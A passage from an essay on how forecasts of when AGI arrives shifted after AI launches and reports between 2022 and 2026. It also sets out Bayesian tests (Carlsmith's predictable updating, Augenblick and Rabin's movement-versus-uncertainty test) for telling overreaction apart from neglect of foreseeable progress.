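Wiblin also thought the excitement of early 2025 went somewhat beyond what people believed. His example was *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its writers expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than the scenario depicts. Someone who judged opinion by the scenario's popularity would have thought even its writers' timelines were shorter than they were.

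During 2025, the Metaculus median moved to November 2033. One salient launch that year, GPT-5 in August, was followed by reassessments in the other direction. Two weeks after the launch, Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been somewhat faster than its historical rate but had involved no very large jumps.

Timelines shortened again in early 2026. Over the winter holidays, programmers and non-programmers shared what they had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A Google engineer reported that Claude Code took an hour to reproduce a prototype of a system whose design her team had explored for a year. In early February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day. Twelve days later, a cheaper Anthropic model matched or beat the bigger ones on some important tests.

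In an update that month, Wiblin judged that opinion had probably swung too far from urgency to calm during 2025, and was probably now swinging too far back. From past experience, he expected that "the vibe shift will be even larger than the actual shift in AI capabilities". He thought the new excitement had some basis, but suggested that AI might have crossed a threshold of usefulness without improving any faster.

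Wiblin's judgement is informed, since he followed both swings closely and his own expectations changed with them. But he compares changes in mood with changes in technology, and there is no common scale for judging which moved further. His remark about *AI 2027* also implies that mood can overshoot without forecasts overshooting by the same amount.

### The AI Futures Project in 2026

The AI Futures Project gives reasons for its changes and also reports when little has changed, which makes its forecasts more useful than general impressions of the mood. Its members' medians for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, moved as follows in the first two updates of 2026:

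| Forecaster | Before April | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

The April update followed the launches of early 2026, but the AI Futures Project based it mostly on measurements. METR had released a new version of its time horizon test, and results for three new models continued the fast trend of the previous two years. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The project also cited Claude Code's fast-growing revenue and, with less weight, the views of researchers at AI companies who expected automation even sooner.

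Kokotajlo's other reason was his impression of Opus 4.6, which led him to cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest time horizon at 80% success was about 1.5 hours in April. Three working years are about 6,000 hours, so by simple extrapolation his change reduced the number of doublings still needed from 12 to 10.4.

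| Doubling time | Required time horizon | Months until an AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 66 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 48 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 42 |

The faster trend shortens the wait by 18 months, and the lower requirement shortens it by another 6. If we apply the lower requirement first, it accounts for 9 of the 24 months. In this calculation, the impression of Opus 4.6 therefore explains between a quarter and just over a third of the change. Kokotajlo's model produces earlier dates because it allows progress to accelerate, so the shares may differ in that model.

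Lifland's forecast is a rough check. His median moved by more than a year and a half, about as much as Kokotajlo's, and the AI Futures Project doesn't list a lower requirement among his reasons. But Kokotajlo's change was larger as a share of the time remaining, at nearly 40% compared with just under 30% for Lifland. We would expect this if the measurements moved both forecasts and the impression moved Kokotajlo's a little further.

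The measurements were also uncertain. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours at 50% success, but *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is barely above the previous best model's five hours, and the high end would be an enormous advance. With a range this wide, a forecaster's impression of the model may affect which values seem believable.

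In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described their timelines as slightly shorter but not much changed. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about seven months and Lifland's by about five. The bigger change was in their methods. They now preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals:

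months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Reaching 20 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

This method depends partly on how much faster people feel they work. Kokotajlo considered an April survey in which Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, and METR's second trial with software developers, whose estimates ranged from 1.04 to 1.2. The formula gives September 2027 with an uplift of 4 and May 2029 with 1.2. That 20-month gap is larger than Kokotajlo's whole change in April. Lifland and colleagues accept that the staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that the trend is still informative unless the overestimate has been growing. Excitement about each new model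 could make it grow.

The largest change of the year came in November, after a report rather than a launch. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

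Five days after the report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave new forecasts, focusing on a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, had given this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

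Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest source of the change. They estimated that it implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, and even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. Readers can compare the new estimate with this previously published probability, which makes the change easier to examine than one based on an impression. But the forecasters wrote quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and had not worked out why their model had failed. Their various methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

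Other forecasters changed their timelines at the same time. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a "strong update" towards shorter timelines because AI was already speeding up research more than he had realised, and the speedup was growing faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of these changes but worried that some people were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

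Mowshowitz also thought that many people were making changes they should have made months earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already described a similar pace. If so, METR's report moved forecasts partly by drawing attention to old information. But AI companies benefit when people believe their technology is advancing quickly, so a forecaster could reasonably have discounted their statements until an outside evaluator examined the evidence. In that case, the report provided new evidence for a familiar conclusion.

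In February, Wiblin judged that opinion was overshooting, but he did not know then whether progress had sped up. If METR is right that progress had been faster since October 2025, the renewed urgency was less excessive than it seemed.

### An expert panel asked twice

People who publish their timelines may not be typical, and those whose views have changed have more to write about. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, is less affected by this problem because the institute questions its members on a schedule. It asked them in summer 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Members answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

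The Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% moved higher and 11% moved lower. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

These changes are small compared with the swings Wiblin described, and they occurred over a period that included both the calm of late 2025 and the launches of early 2026. They can't come from newcomers, since the same people answered both times. The typical panel member seems to have been much steadier than the public discussion.

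But one point on this scale is a very large step, such as from electricity to agriculture. A panel member could have moved her AGI date from 2045 to 2035 without changing her answer by a full point. The question is also about AI's impact by a fixed year, which depends on how quickly people adopt AI as well as on when it arrives. The panel gave its median AGI date of 2050 only in the second of these surveys, so there is no earlier date to compare it with. A member who became more sceptical in October and more excited in February could also have given the same answer both times.

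Forecasters can also be wrong to leave their forecasts unchanged. In the same survey, the panel's experts and superforecasters expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### What an event study would need

Large changes in forecasts sometimes followed launches between 2022 and 2026, but they also followed papers and reports. We can't tell from the forecasts how much of any change a launch caused, because two forecasts made months apart span many events and often come from different people, and few forecasters wrote down beforehand what they expected of the next model.

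Economists use event studies to measure how an announcement affects a company's share price. They compare the price just before and just after the announcement, then subtract the change they would have expected anyway. Four things would make such a study possible for AI timelines.

Researchers would need daily forecasts from a fixed group of people, with each person's answers kept separate. Everyone would have to answer on schedule, whether or not they had changed their minds, so that a launch couldn't affect who took part. Regular questions would also reduce the problem Kokotajlo described, because people would revisit their timelines in ordinary weeks too. If daily forecasts were too much work, each person could answer once a week on a randomly assigned day.

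Researchers would also have to decide in advance which launches to study, for example every new flagship model from a list of companies. Otherwise they could see a jump and then look for something to explain it, as commenters did after the Metaculus drop of April 2022. When three major models come out in two weeks, as in February 2026, they would nearly always find a candidate. They would need to record when reliable rumours began, since forecasts may move before a launch that people expect.

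To separate a launch's information from its salience, the study needs a measure of surprise. Before each launch, the group could forecast the new model's time horizon. The surprise is the difference between the measured result and the group's median forecast, divided by the spread of the forecast. Researchers could measure salience separately, by the number of people who try the model or the amount of news coverage in its first week. They could then estimate:

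years cut from the median = a + b × surprise + c × salience + error

Here *a* is the change in a week without surprise or salience, *b* is the effect of surprise, and *c* is the effect of salience among equally surprising launches. The delay between a launch and METR's measurement would also help, because changes in the first few days must come from first impressions, coverage and the company's own results, while changes after METR publishes may come from its measurement.

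A positive c would not prove a bias, because many people may try a model for useful abilities that the test misses. Researchers would therefore have to check whether forecasts later reversed. Suppose the group's median date moves 12 months earlier in the week after a salient launch, then moves back 5 months over the next three months. New evidence pointing the other way could explain one such reversal. If forecasts reversed on average over many launches, forecasters could have predicted part of the reversal on the day they moved their dates earlier.

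The number of launches would limit such a study more than the number of forecasters. If salient launches moved the group's median forecast three months further on average than equally surprising obscure ones, and effects within each kind had a standard deviation of six months, researchers would need about 60 launches of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting thousands more forecasters would not help much, because they would all be reacting to the same launches.

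## When is a jump after a launch a mistake?

If a forecaster shortens her timeline after nearly every launch, that raises the question of why she didn't shorten it sooner. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised this problem in the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Many people had become more worried about AI after trying models such as GPT-4, and Carlsmith expected the same to happen with later models. The essay is about the risk that AI destroys humanity or its prospects, but the same logic applies to the probability that AGI arrives by a given year.

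### The direction and size of an update

Carlsmith shows that a rational person can sometimes predict which way she will change her mind. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result in a newspaper, can predict that she will probably become surer. There is a 99% chance that her confidence will rise by one percentage point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99, so the average change is zero.

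Carlsmith's main example is about a future model, GPT-6. A person thinks it has an 80% chance of being "scary smart". If it is, she will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate today should therefore be:

80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%

She is 80% sure that she will become more worried. But her estimate would rise by only 8 points if GPT-6 is scary smart, and would fall by 32 if it isn't:

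80% × 8 − 20% × 32 = 0

If the average weren't zero, she would already have a reason to change her estimate.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2034. She thinks the next big model has an 80% chance of being good, which would raise her probability to 55%, and a 20% chance of disappointing her, which would lower it to 30%. She can be unbiased and still expect most launches to bring her forecast forward. This is a problem only if the rare disappointments lower her probability too little to balance the frequent small rises.

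This rule applies to probabilities but not to medians. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI will arrive in 2030 and a 40% chance that it will arrive in 2060, and that she will soon learn which. Her median is now 2030. Once she learns the answer, it will be either 2030 or 2060, with a probability-weighted average of 2042. She should therefore expect her median to move 12 years later on average, even though her probabilities are consistent. To check whether launches move forecasts too far, researchers should track the probability that forecasters assign to AGI arriving by a fixed year.

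### How far can an expected launch move a forecast?

The rule also limits how often a probability can grow by a large factor. Let p be a forecaster's probability today and q the chance that it will later grow x-fold. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, its average later value would be q × x × p. That can't be more than p, so:

q ≤ 1/x

A consistent forecaster can never give more than a 50% chance that her probability will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold.

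Carlsmith's own estimate ran into this limit. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. These numbers implied that if such systems were built, he would be about 92% confident of surviving them. But when he imagined facing them, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate, which in 2021 he should have thought less than 50% likely to happen.

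The forecaster who spent an evening with a coding agent also doubled her probability of AGI by the end of 2030, from 25% to 50%. A doubling is not rare enough to show that she made a mistake. Whether she did depends partly on how likely she had thought such an evening was, because an observation with probability q can raise a probability from p to at most p/q.

Suppose she had been 70% sure that she would soon see an agent do two weeks of work in under an hour. Seeing it could then raise her probability from 25% to 36% at most. If 50% is the right probability after that evening, she should have been at 35% or higher before it. So either her earlier probability was too low or her later one is too high, but she can't determine which from the arithmetic alone.

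A real surprise can justify a much larger change. For example, the AI Futures Project's models had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR reported in November 2026. Observing something that had a 4% chance can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by up to 25. Lifland and colleagues called the acceleration "very unexpected", and if it was, they may have made no mistake either before or after the report, even though their forecasts changed a lot.

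### Overweighting and neglect

If a forecaster's probabilities before and after a launch are inconsistent, either she gave too much weight to the encounter and her new predicted date is too early, or she had neglected foreseeable progress and her old one was too late.

Carlsmith mostly blames neglect for his own changes of mind. He distinguishes his "head" (his explicit beliefs) from his "gut" (his sense of what is real). In his head, he had expected language models to improve quickly, but when he tried the newest ones in 2023, he was still surprised in his gut.

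Carlsmith was also surprised that April by a research paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself. But months earlier he had agreed with a friend that intelligent agents would soon live in simulations, so he already expected results like the paper's.

A gut that can't imagine the future can also distort an estimate made today. Suppose the person in the GPT-6 example imagines a scary smart model only vaguely, and thinks that it would put the risk at 20%. Her estimate today is then:

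80% × 20% + 20% × 10% = 18%

When she meets the model, her estimate jumps to 50%. If that reaction is sound, she should have been at 42% all along. Carlsmith points out that someone could exploit the inconsistency. Suppose she agrees today to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, with the sale going ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 by then, so this looks like a good deal. When the sale goes ahead, she thinks she is giving up something worth $50. (The example ignores the difficulty of collecting the money.)

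Neglect could affect AGI dates in the same way. A forecaster might say, if asked, that agents will probably do two-week jobs by 2027, but not work out what that implies for her AGI date until she sees an agent complete such a job.

### What ChatGPT showed Matthew Barnett

Early in 2022 the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett offered to bet against people with short timelines. By December, shortly after ChatGPT came out, he had changed his mind substantially. His *Updating my AI timelines* (2022) gives a median of about 2047 for transformative AI, which he defined as the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or an event of similar significance.

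The change came partly from his experience with language models, including ChatGPT. He had expected them to struggle to reason reliably through many steps, but using them persuaded him that this was a weaker barrier than he had thought. He did not credit GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, with major new capabilities, and attributed the change to "my own prior state of ignorance".

In the discussion below the post, Barnett wrote that he had never been good at prompting GPT-3, and its dialogue was often incoherent. ChatGPT showed him that GPT-3 had been stronger than he thought, which changed his mind more than almost anything else he had seen from a language model. He added that he should perhaps have trusted his own model's forecast of human-level language models by 2030.

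Barnett's account is good evidence that neglect happens, because he names public information he had failed to use. It doesn't show that his new date was right. He gave several other reasons for the change, including a new timelines model with a median of 2037, the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, and a lower estimate of how long regulation would delay progress, so we can't tell how much of the change came from using ChatGPT.

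It is also unclear how much ChatGPT had improved. One reader reported that an older model often gave nonsense answers to puzzles about cause and effect, such as whether a window would still break if only one of two people threw a rock at it. ChatGPT handled such puzzles well. But the older model answered correctly when another reader later gave it a rock puzzle.

This matters because a forecaster who confuses old abilities with new ones can neglect progress and then overweight it. Suppose an old model's ability is 60 on some scale, but she thinks it is 40 because she used it badly. A new model scores 65 and is so easy to use that she judges it correctly. She sees a 25-point improvement when the actual improvement was 5 points. She is right to raise her opinion of current AI, but if she concludes that AI improves by 25 points with every launch, her forecast date will be much too early.

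Barnett also noticed that almost everyone he saw was moving towards shorter timelines, except people who already expected transformative AI within 5 to 15 years and a few others. Earlier neglect of rapid progress would explain this pattern, since people who had already taken that progress into account had less to correct. But they also had less room to shorten their timelines, so the pattern is only weak evidence against overweighting.

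### Should a forecaster trust her later self?

Carlsmith tends to trust the later forecast because his future self will have more data and because he thinks being close to something helps people grasp what it means. He compares a journalist, who may have the right number of casualties, with a soldier, who knows what a casualty is.

The comparison works better for the risk of catastrophe than for dates. Someone who has only an abstract idea of superintelligence may underestimate how dangerous it would be, and seeing a powerful system might correct that. A date is more like the journalist's number. Watching an agent work may help a forecaster understand what automated office work would be like, but she still needs measurements and trends to estimate when it will arrive.

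Carlsmith gives a counterexample himself. A person who is afraid of flying may know that a crash will seem much more likely to her once she is on board. She shouldn't raise her estimate now to match. Her fear on board is not evidence, because she learns almost nothing about how often planes crash by sitting in one.

An evening with a coding agent lies between these cases. It gives the forecaster some information about agents, but her astonishment may be out of proportion to it. Her past forecasts could help her judge whether it is. If her earlier jumps after launches usually proved too small, she has some reason to trust the next one.

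A forecaster also has to be even-handed. Carlsmith argues that if his future self sees advanced AI and feels less afraid, he should take that seriously too. If a forecaster trusts her reaction when a model impresses her but dismisses it when a model disappoints her, her timeline will get shorter whatever the evidence.

She also shouldn't reject a new estimate just because it doesn't fit her old one. Carlsmith warns that an old number may have been badly wrong, and that it is then best to admit the mistake and move as far as the evidence requires.

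### The record of forecasts

If forecasters have usually expected too little of AI, neglect becomes a more plausible explanation for their jumps. The clearest record comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities they had given to the AI results that later occurred:

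| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. The results were linked to some degree, because faster progress in language models made all of them more likely, so the record is somewhere between one unlucky surprise and overwhelming evidence of a mistake.

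These forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as was. Their low AI forecasts therefore probably reflect how they thought about AI, rather than about technology in general. Across all 38 questions resolved so far, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that continued existing trends, although many of the questions concerned slow changes that suited such a rule.

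People who already expected rapid progress made smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
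| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Some forecasts of AI progress were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd found that the heads of AI companies had also been slightly too optimistic. The direction of the error can depend on what is being forecast. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that people in an earlier forecasting tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks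 but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

Neglect therefore explains some people's jumps better than others'. A forecaster who agreed with the superforecasters of 2022 probably had a lot to correct. Overweighting is a more serious possibility if a launch shortened the timeline of someone who already expected events to follow *AI 2027*, since she had little to correct.

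Success on short-term questions doesn't show who is right about AGI, either. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with views about long-term risks.

Hindsight can also make an outcome look more predictable than it was. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems with a prize of $1 million each. In September 2026, Scientific American reported that an OpenAI model had solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. A solution 14 years before the deadline doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong, because the forecast covered any solution by 2040.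 To show that the experts neglected evidence, a critic would have to point to evidence available in 2025 that justified a higher number.

### Weak and strong evidence

Experiments suggest that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) asked 500 people to judge which of two equally likely possibilities was true after seeing one piece of evidence, and varied its strength over 16 levels. Participants treated the very weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was.

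Augenblick and colleagues fitted a formula to the answers. If S is the natural logarithm of the correct likelihood ratio, people acted as if it were:

perceived S = 0.88 × S^0.76

The table shows what this implies for someone who starts at 50%:

| Correct likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on | Correct probability | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.09 | 51% | 52% |
| 1.2 | 1.27 | 55% | 56% |
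| 3 | 2.6 | 75% | 72% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 91% | 84% |

People tend to overreact to evidence with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8 and underreact to stronger evidence. A viral screenshot is weak evidence, so the formula predicts that people will make too much of it. Years of steady improvement across many tests are strong evidence, and people may make too little of them. Augenblick and colleagues also found that participants gave too little weight to the number of signals they had seen. A forecaster could therefore neglect the long trend and overweight this week's demonstration.

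But the errors in the table are too small to explain a large jump. To move her median to 2030, the forecaster with the coding agent had to treat her evening as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the correct ratio was 1.2, then by the formula she would have treated it as 1.27. Participants in the experiment also knew how strong each piece of evidence was, whereas she had to judge that for herself. If she overweighted the evening, she probably misjudged what it showed.

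### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Researchers usually don't know the correct likelihood ratio of a launch, so they can't check an update directly. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test that doesn't require knowing the ratio. When people learn something, they should on average become more certain, so someone who keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain is probably reacting to uninformative things.

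The test needs only a series of probabilities for the same event. Movement is the sum of the squared changes. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a consistent forecaster:

average movement = average fall in uncertainty

Let p be today's probability and p′ tomorrow's. For a consistent forecaster, the average of p′ is p, so the average of (p′ − p)² is the average of p′² minus p². The average fall from p(1 − p) to p′(1 − p′) is the same.

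Carlsmith's example illustrates the rule. With an 80% chance of moving from 42% to 50% and a 20% chance of falling to 10%, the average squared movement is 0.8 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.32² = 0.0256. Uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.2436 to 0.218.

Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by the end of 2030 rises from 20% to 30% after a launch, falls back to 20% over the following months, and then does the same after a second launch. Her movement is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. Her uncertainty is 0.16 at both the start and the end, so she has resolved none of it, and all 0.04 is excess movement.

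One possible cause is a form of availability. Carlsmith mentions the AI researcher Katja Grace's suggestion that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that different parts are salient at different times. A forecaster might think about impressive demonstrations after a launch and report 30%, then think about unsolved problems a few months later and report 20%, without learning anything new.

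Recency can produce the same pattern. In Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin's *Base-Rate Neglect* (2019), people give too little weight to what they believed before, so their beliefs mostly reflect the latest evidence. Augenblick and Rabin simulated such people and found that a small bias can cause a lot of movement in beliefs. When the simulated people raised their prior odds to the power of 0.95 instead of 1, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 14%, and at 0.85 the excess was 66%.

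Augenblick and Rabin then applied the test to 3,408 people who had forecast 291 geopolitical events. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to move too much in the second half, so this seems to be a fairly stable trait. The events were not about AI, and forecasters were paid for taking part but not for accuracy.

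Augenblick and colleagues applied the same test to sports bets and to the prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news carried little information about it, and too little near the end, when news carried a lot. If AGI is many years away, forecasts of it resemble the early stage, when people tend to overreact, but if it is close, people may be underreacting.

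### Why one series proves little

The forecaster who went from 20% to 30% and back twice may still have been consistent. By the 1/x limit, a rise from 20% to 30% has a chance of at most 20/30, or 2/3. For the fall back to 20%, consider the probability that AGI will *not* arrive by 2030, which rises from 70% to 80%. Its chance of doing so is at most 70/80, or 7/8. One full cycle therefore has a chance of at most:

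2/3 × 7/8 = 7/12, or about 58%

A consistent forecaster has up to a 34% chance of showing two cycles, which is unremarkable. The chance of ten cycles is at most (7/12)^10, or just under 0.5%. Even ten wouldn't prove a particular person was biased. Among 1,000 consistent forecasters, four or five could show ten such cycles by chance, and a search for the most erratic forecasters would find them. The limit also assumes that someone chose 20% and 30% before seeing the series.

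Augenblick and Rabin derived a cut-off for total movement that doesn't depend on choosing a pattern. For a series that starts at 20% and continues until the outcome is known, a consistent forecaster has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.2. Reaching that total would take more than 200 ten-point swings. They deliberately set a cautious cut-off, but four swings are still too few to establish much.

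Consistent forecasts can even rise and fall in a predictable pattern. In an example by Augenblick and Rabin, two politicians take turns to speak, and the first to make a gaffe loses the election. If each speech has a 25% chance of a gaffe, the politician who speaks first has a 43% chance of winning before each of their own speeches and a 57% chance before each of their rival's. The forecast alternates between these two values until someone makes a gaffe. Each small change is likely, but a gaffe would cause a large change in the other direction.

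Ordinary noise can also look like a bias. If a forecaster's reported probability varies at random around her real one with a standard deviation of 5 points, each change adds 0.005 to her expected excess movement. Four changes add 0.02, half the excess in the example. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether she misreports a steady belief or changes her mind from day to day.

The choice of year also matters. The test can't detect a mistake in a move that starts at exactly 50%, because any such move reduces uncertainty by as much as it adds to movement. Researchers who tracked each forecaster's median year would therefore miss the errors they were looking for. An earlier year, to which the forecaster gives perhaps 20%, would be more useful.

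A reliable test needs many series of forecasts about different events, so more forecasts of AGI would not be enough. Researchers could instead ask a group to forecast dozens of AI milestones that will be settled within a year or two, then compare the total movement in the forecasts with the total fall in uncertainty. This could show whether these people overreact to AI news, though they might behave differently when they forecast AGI.

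### Telling overweighting from neglect

Excess movement alone doesn't distinguish the two diagnoses. Suppose a sceptic starts with a 5% chance of AGI by 2034 and raises it by five points after every launch until AGI arrives and she reaches 100%. Her movement is 19 × 0.05² = 0.0475, exactly equal to her initial uncertainty of 0.05 × 0.95, so she passes the test. Yet a consistent forecaster who starts at 5% has only a one in twenty chance of reaching 100%. If many sceptics made the same climb on many different questions, neglect would be the obvious explanation, but the test would not detect it.

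If the test stopped when she reached 50%, it would show a large excess, because her uncertainty would have risen from 0.0475 to 0.25. Someone might conclude that she had overreacted to launches, even though she had been correcting an estimate that was too low.

Later reversals are more informative. They would suggest that forecasters gave the launch too much weight. If forecasters had instead neglected foreseeable progress, their new probabilities should on average stay where they are, or rise again at the next launch if the correction was incomplete. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that a test for reversals is probably better than their own at detecting people who overreact briefly and then correct themselves.

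Suppose forecasters raise their probability that AI will reach some milestone by an average of 10 points across many launches, including disappointing ones. If the probability later falls by 10 points on average, they overweighted the launches. If it doesn't fall, their forecasts before the launches were too low. If it falls by 4 points, they made both mistakes, and 6 of the 10 points were a justified correction.

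In April, August and November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates, with no reversals in between, which fits neglect better than overweighting. But three changes within eight months are a very small sample, and a real, unforeseeable acceleration would have produced the same pattern.

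## What do quiet periods do to forecasts?

Months without a major advance are also evidence, so when a forecast moves back to a later date after a launch, the forecaster did not necessarily give the launch too much weight.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that major AI advances come every three months on average in a fast world and every six months in a slow one, and gives each world a 50% chance. If advances come at random times, the chance of four months without one is e^(−4/3), or 26%, in the fast world and e^(−4/6), or 51%, in the slow one. The likelihood ratio of the silence is therefore:

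e^(−4/3) / e^(−4/6) = 0.51

Her probability that the world is fast falls from 50% to 34%. If an advance then arrives, it is twice as probable at that moment in the fast world as in the slow one. Her odds therefore double, and her probability rises to 51%.

Her AGI forecast should move as well. Say she gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2034 in the fast world and 30% in the slow one, which makes 50% overall. Four quiet months lower this to 44%, and the advance brings it back to 50%. Both changes are correct, though someone who saw only her forecasts might attribute them to excitement after launches and gloom during lulls.

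She could go wrong in two opposite ways. If she counts advances but ignores the silence between them, her timeline never lengthens. If she lets earlier advances fade from memory, a lull lengthens it too much. The table gives her probability of the fast world after two years that end with four quiet months, again starting from 50%:

| Advances in two years | Correct probability | If she ignores silence | If she remembers only the last four months |
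|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (typical of the slow world) | 23% | 94% | 34% |
| 8 (typical of the fast world) | 82% | 99.6% | 34% |

If she ignores quiet periods, she becomes nearly certain of the fast world in both cases, because each advance doubles her odds and nothing lowers them. If she remembers only the last four months, she gives the same answer whatever happened before the lull.

Real launches seem to be more regular than this calculation assumes. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* tracks how long each model has held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4 led for about a year. The top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks. If the timing were random, about a fifth of these leads would have lasted more than 16 weeks, but the longest lead after GPT-4's was just over three months.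 When launches are regular, a short silence means little because no launch was due yet, but an unusually long one means more than the formula implies.

### Overlooking what did not happen

People learn more easily from the presence of something than from its absence, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Researchers first observed it in pigeons in 1969. Rassin's *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* describes a 1980 experiment that established it in people. Participants looked at cards with four symbols each and tried to work out what made a card "good". They needed 17.8 cards on average to find the rule when a certain symbol made a card good, and 62.9 when the absence of that symbol did.

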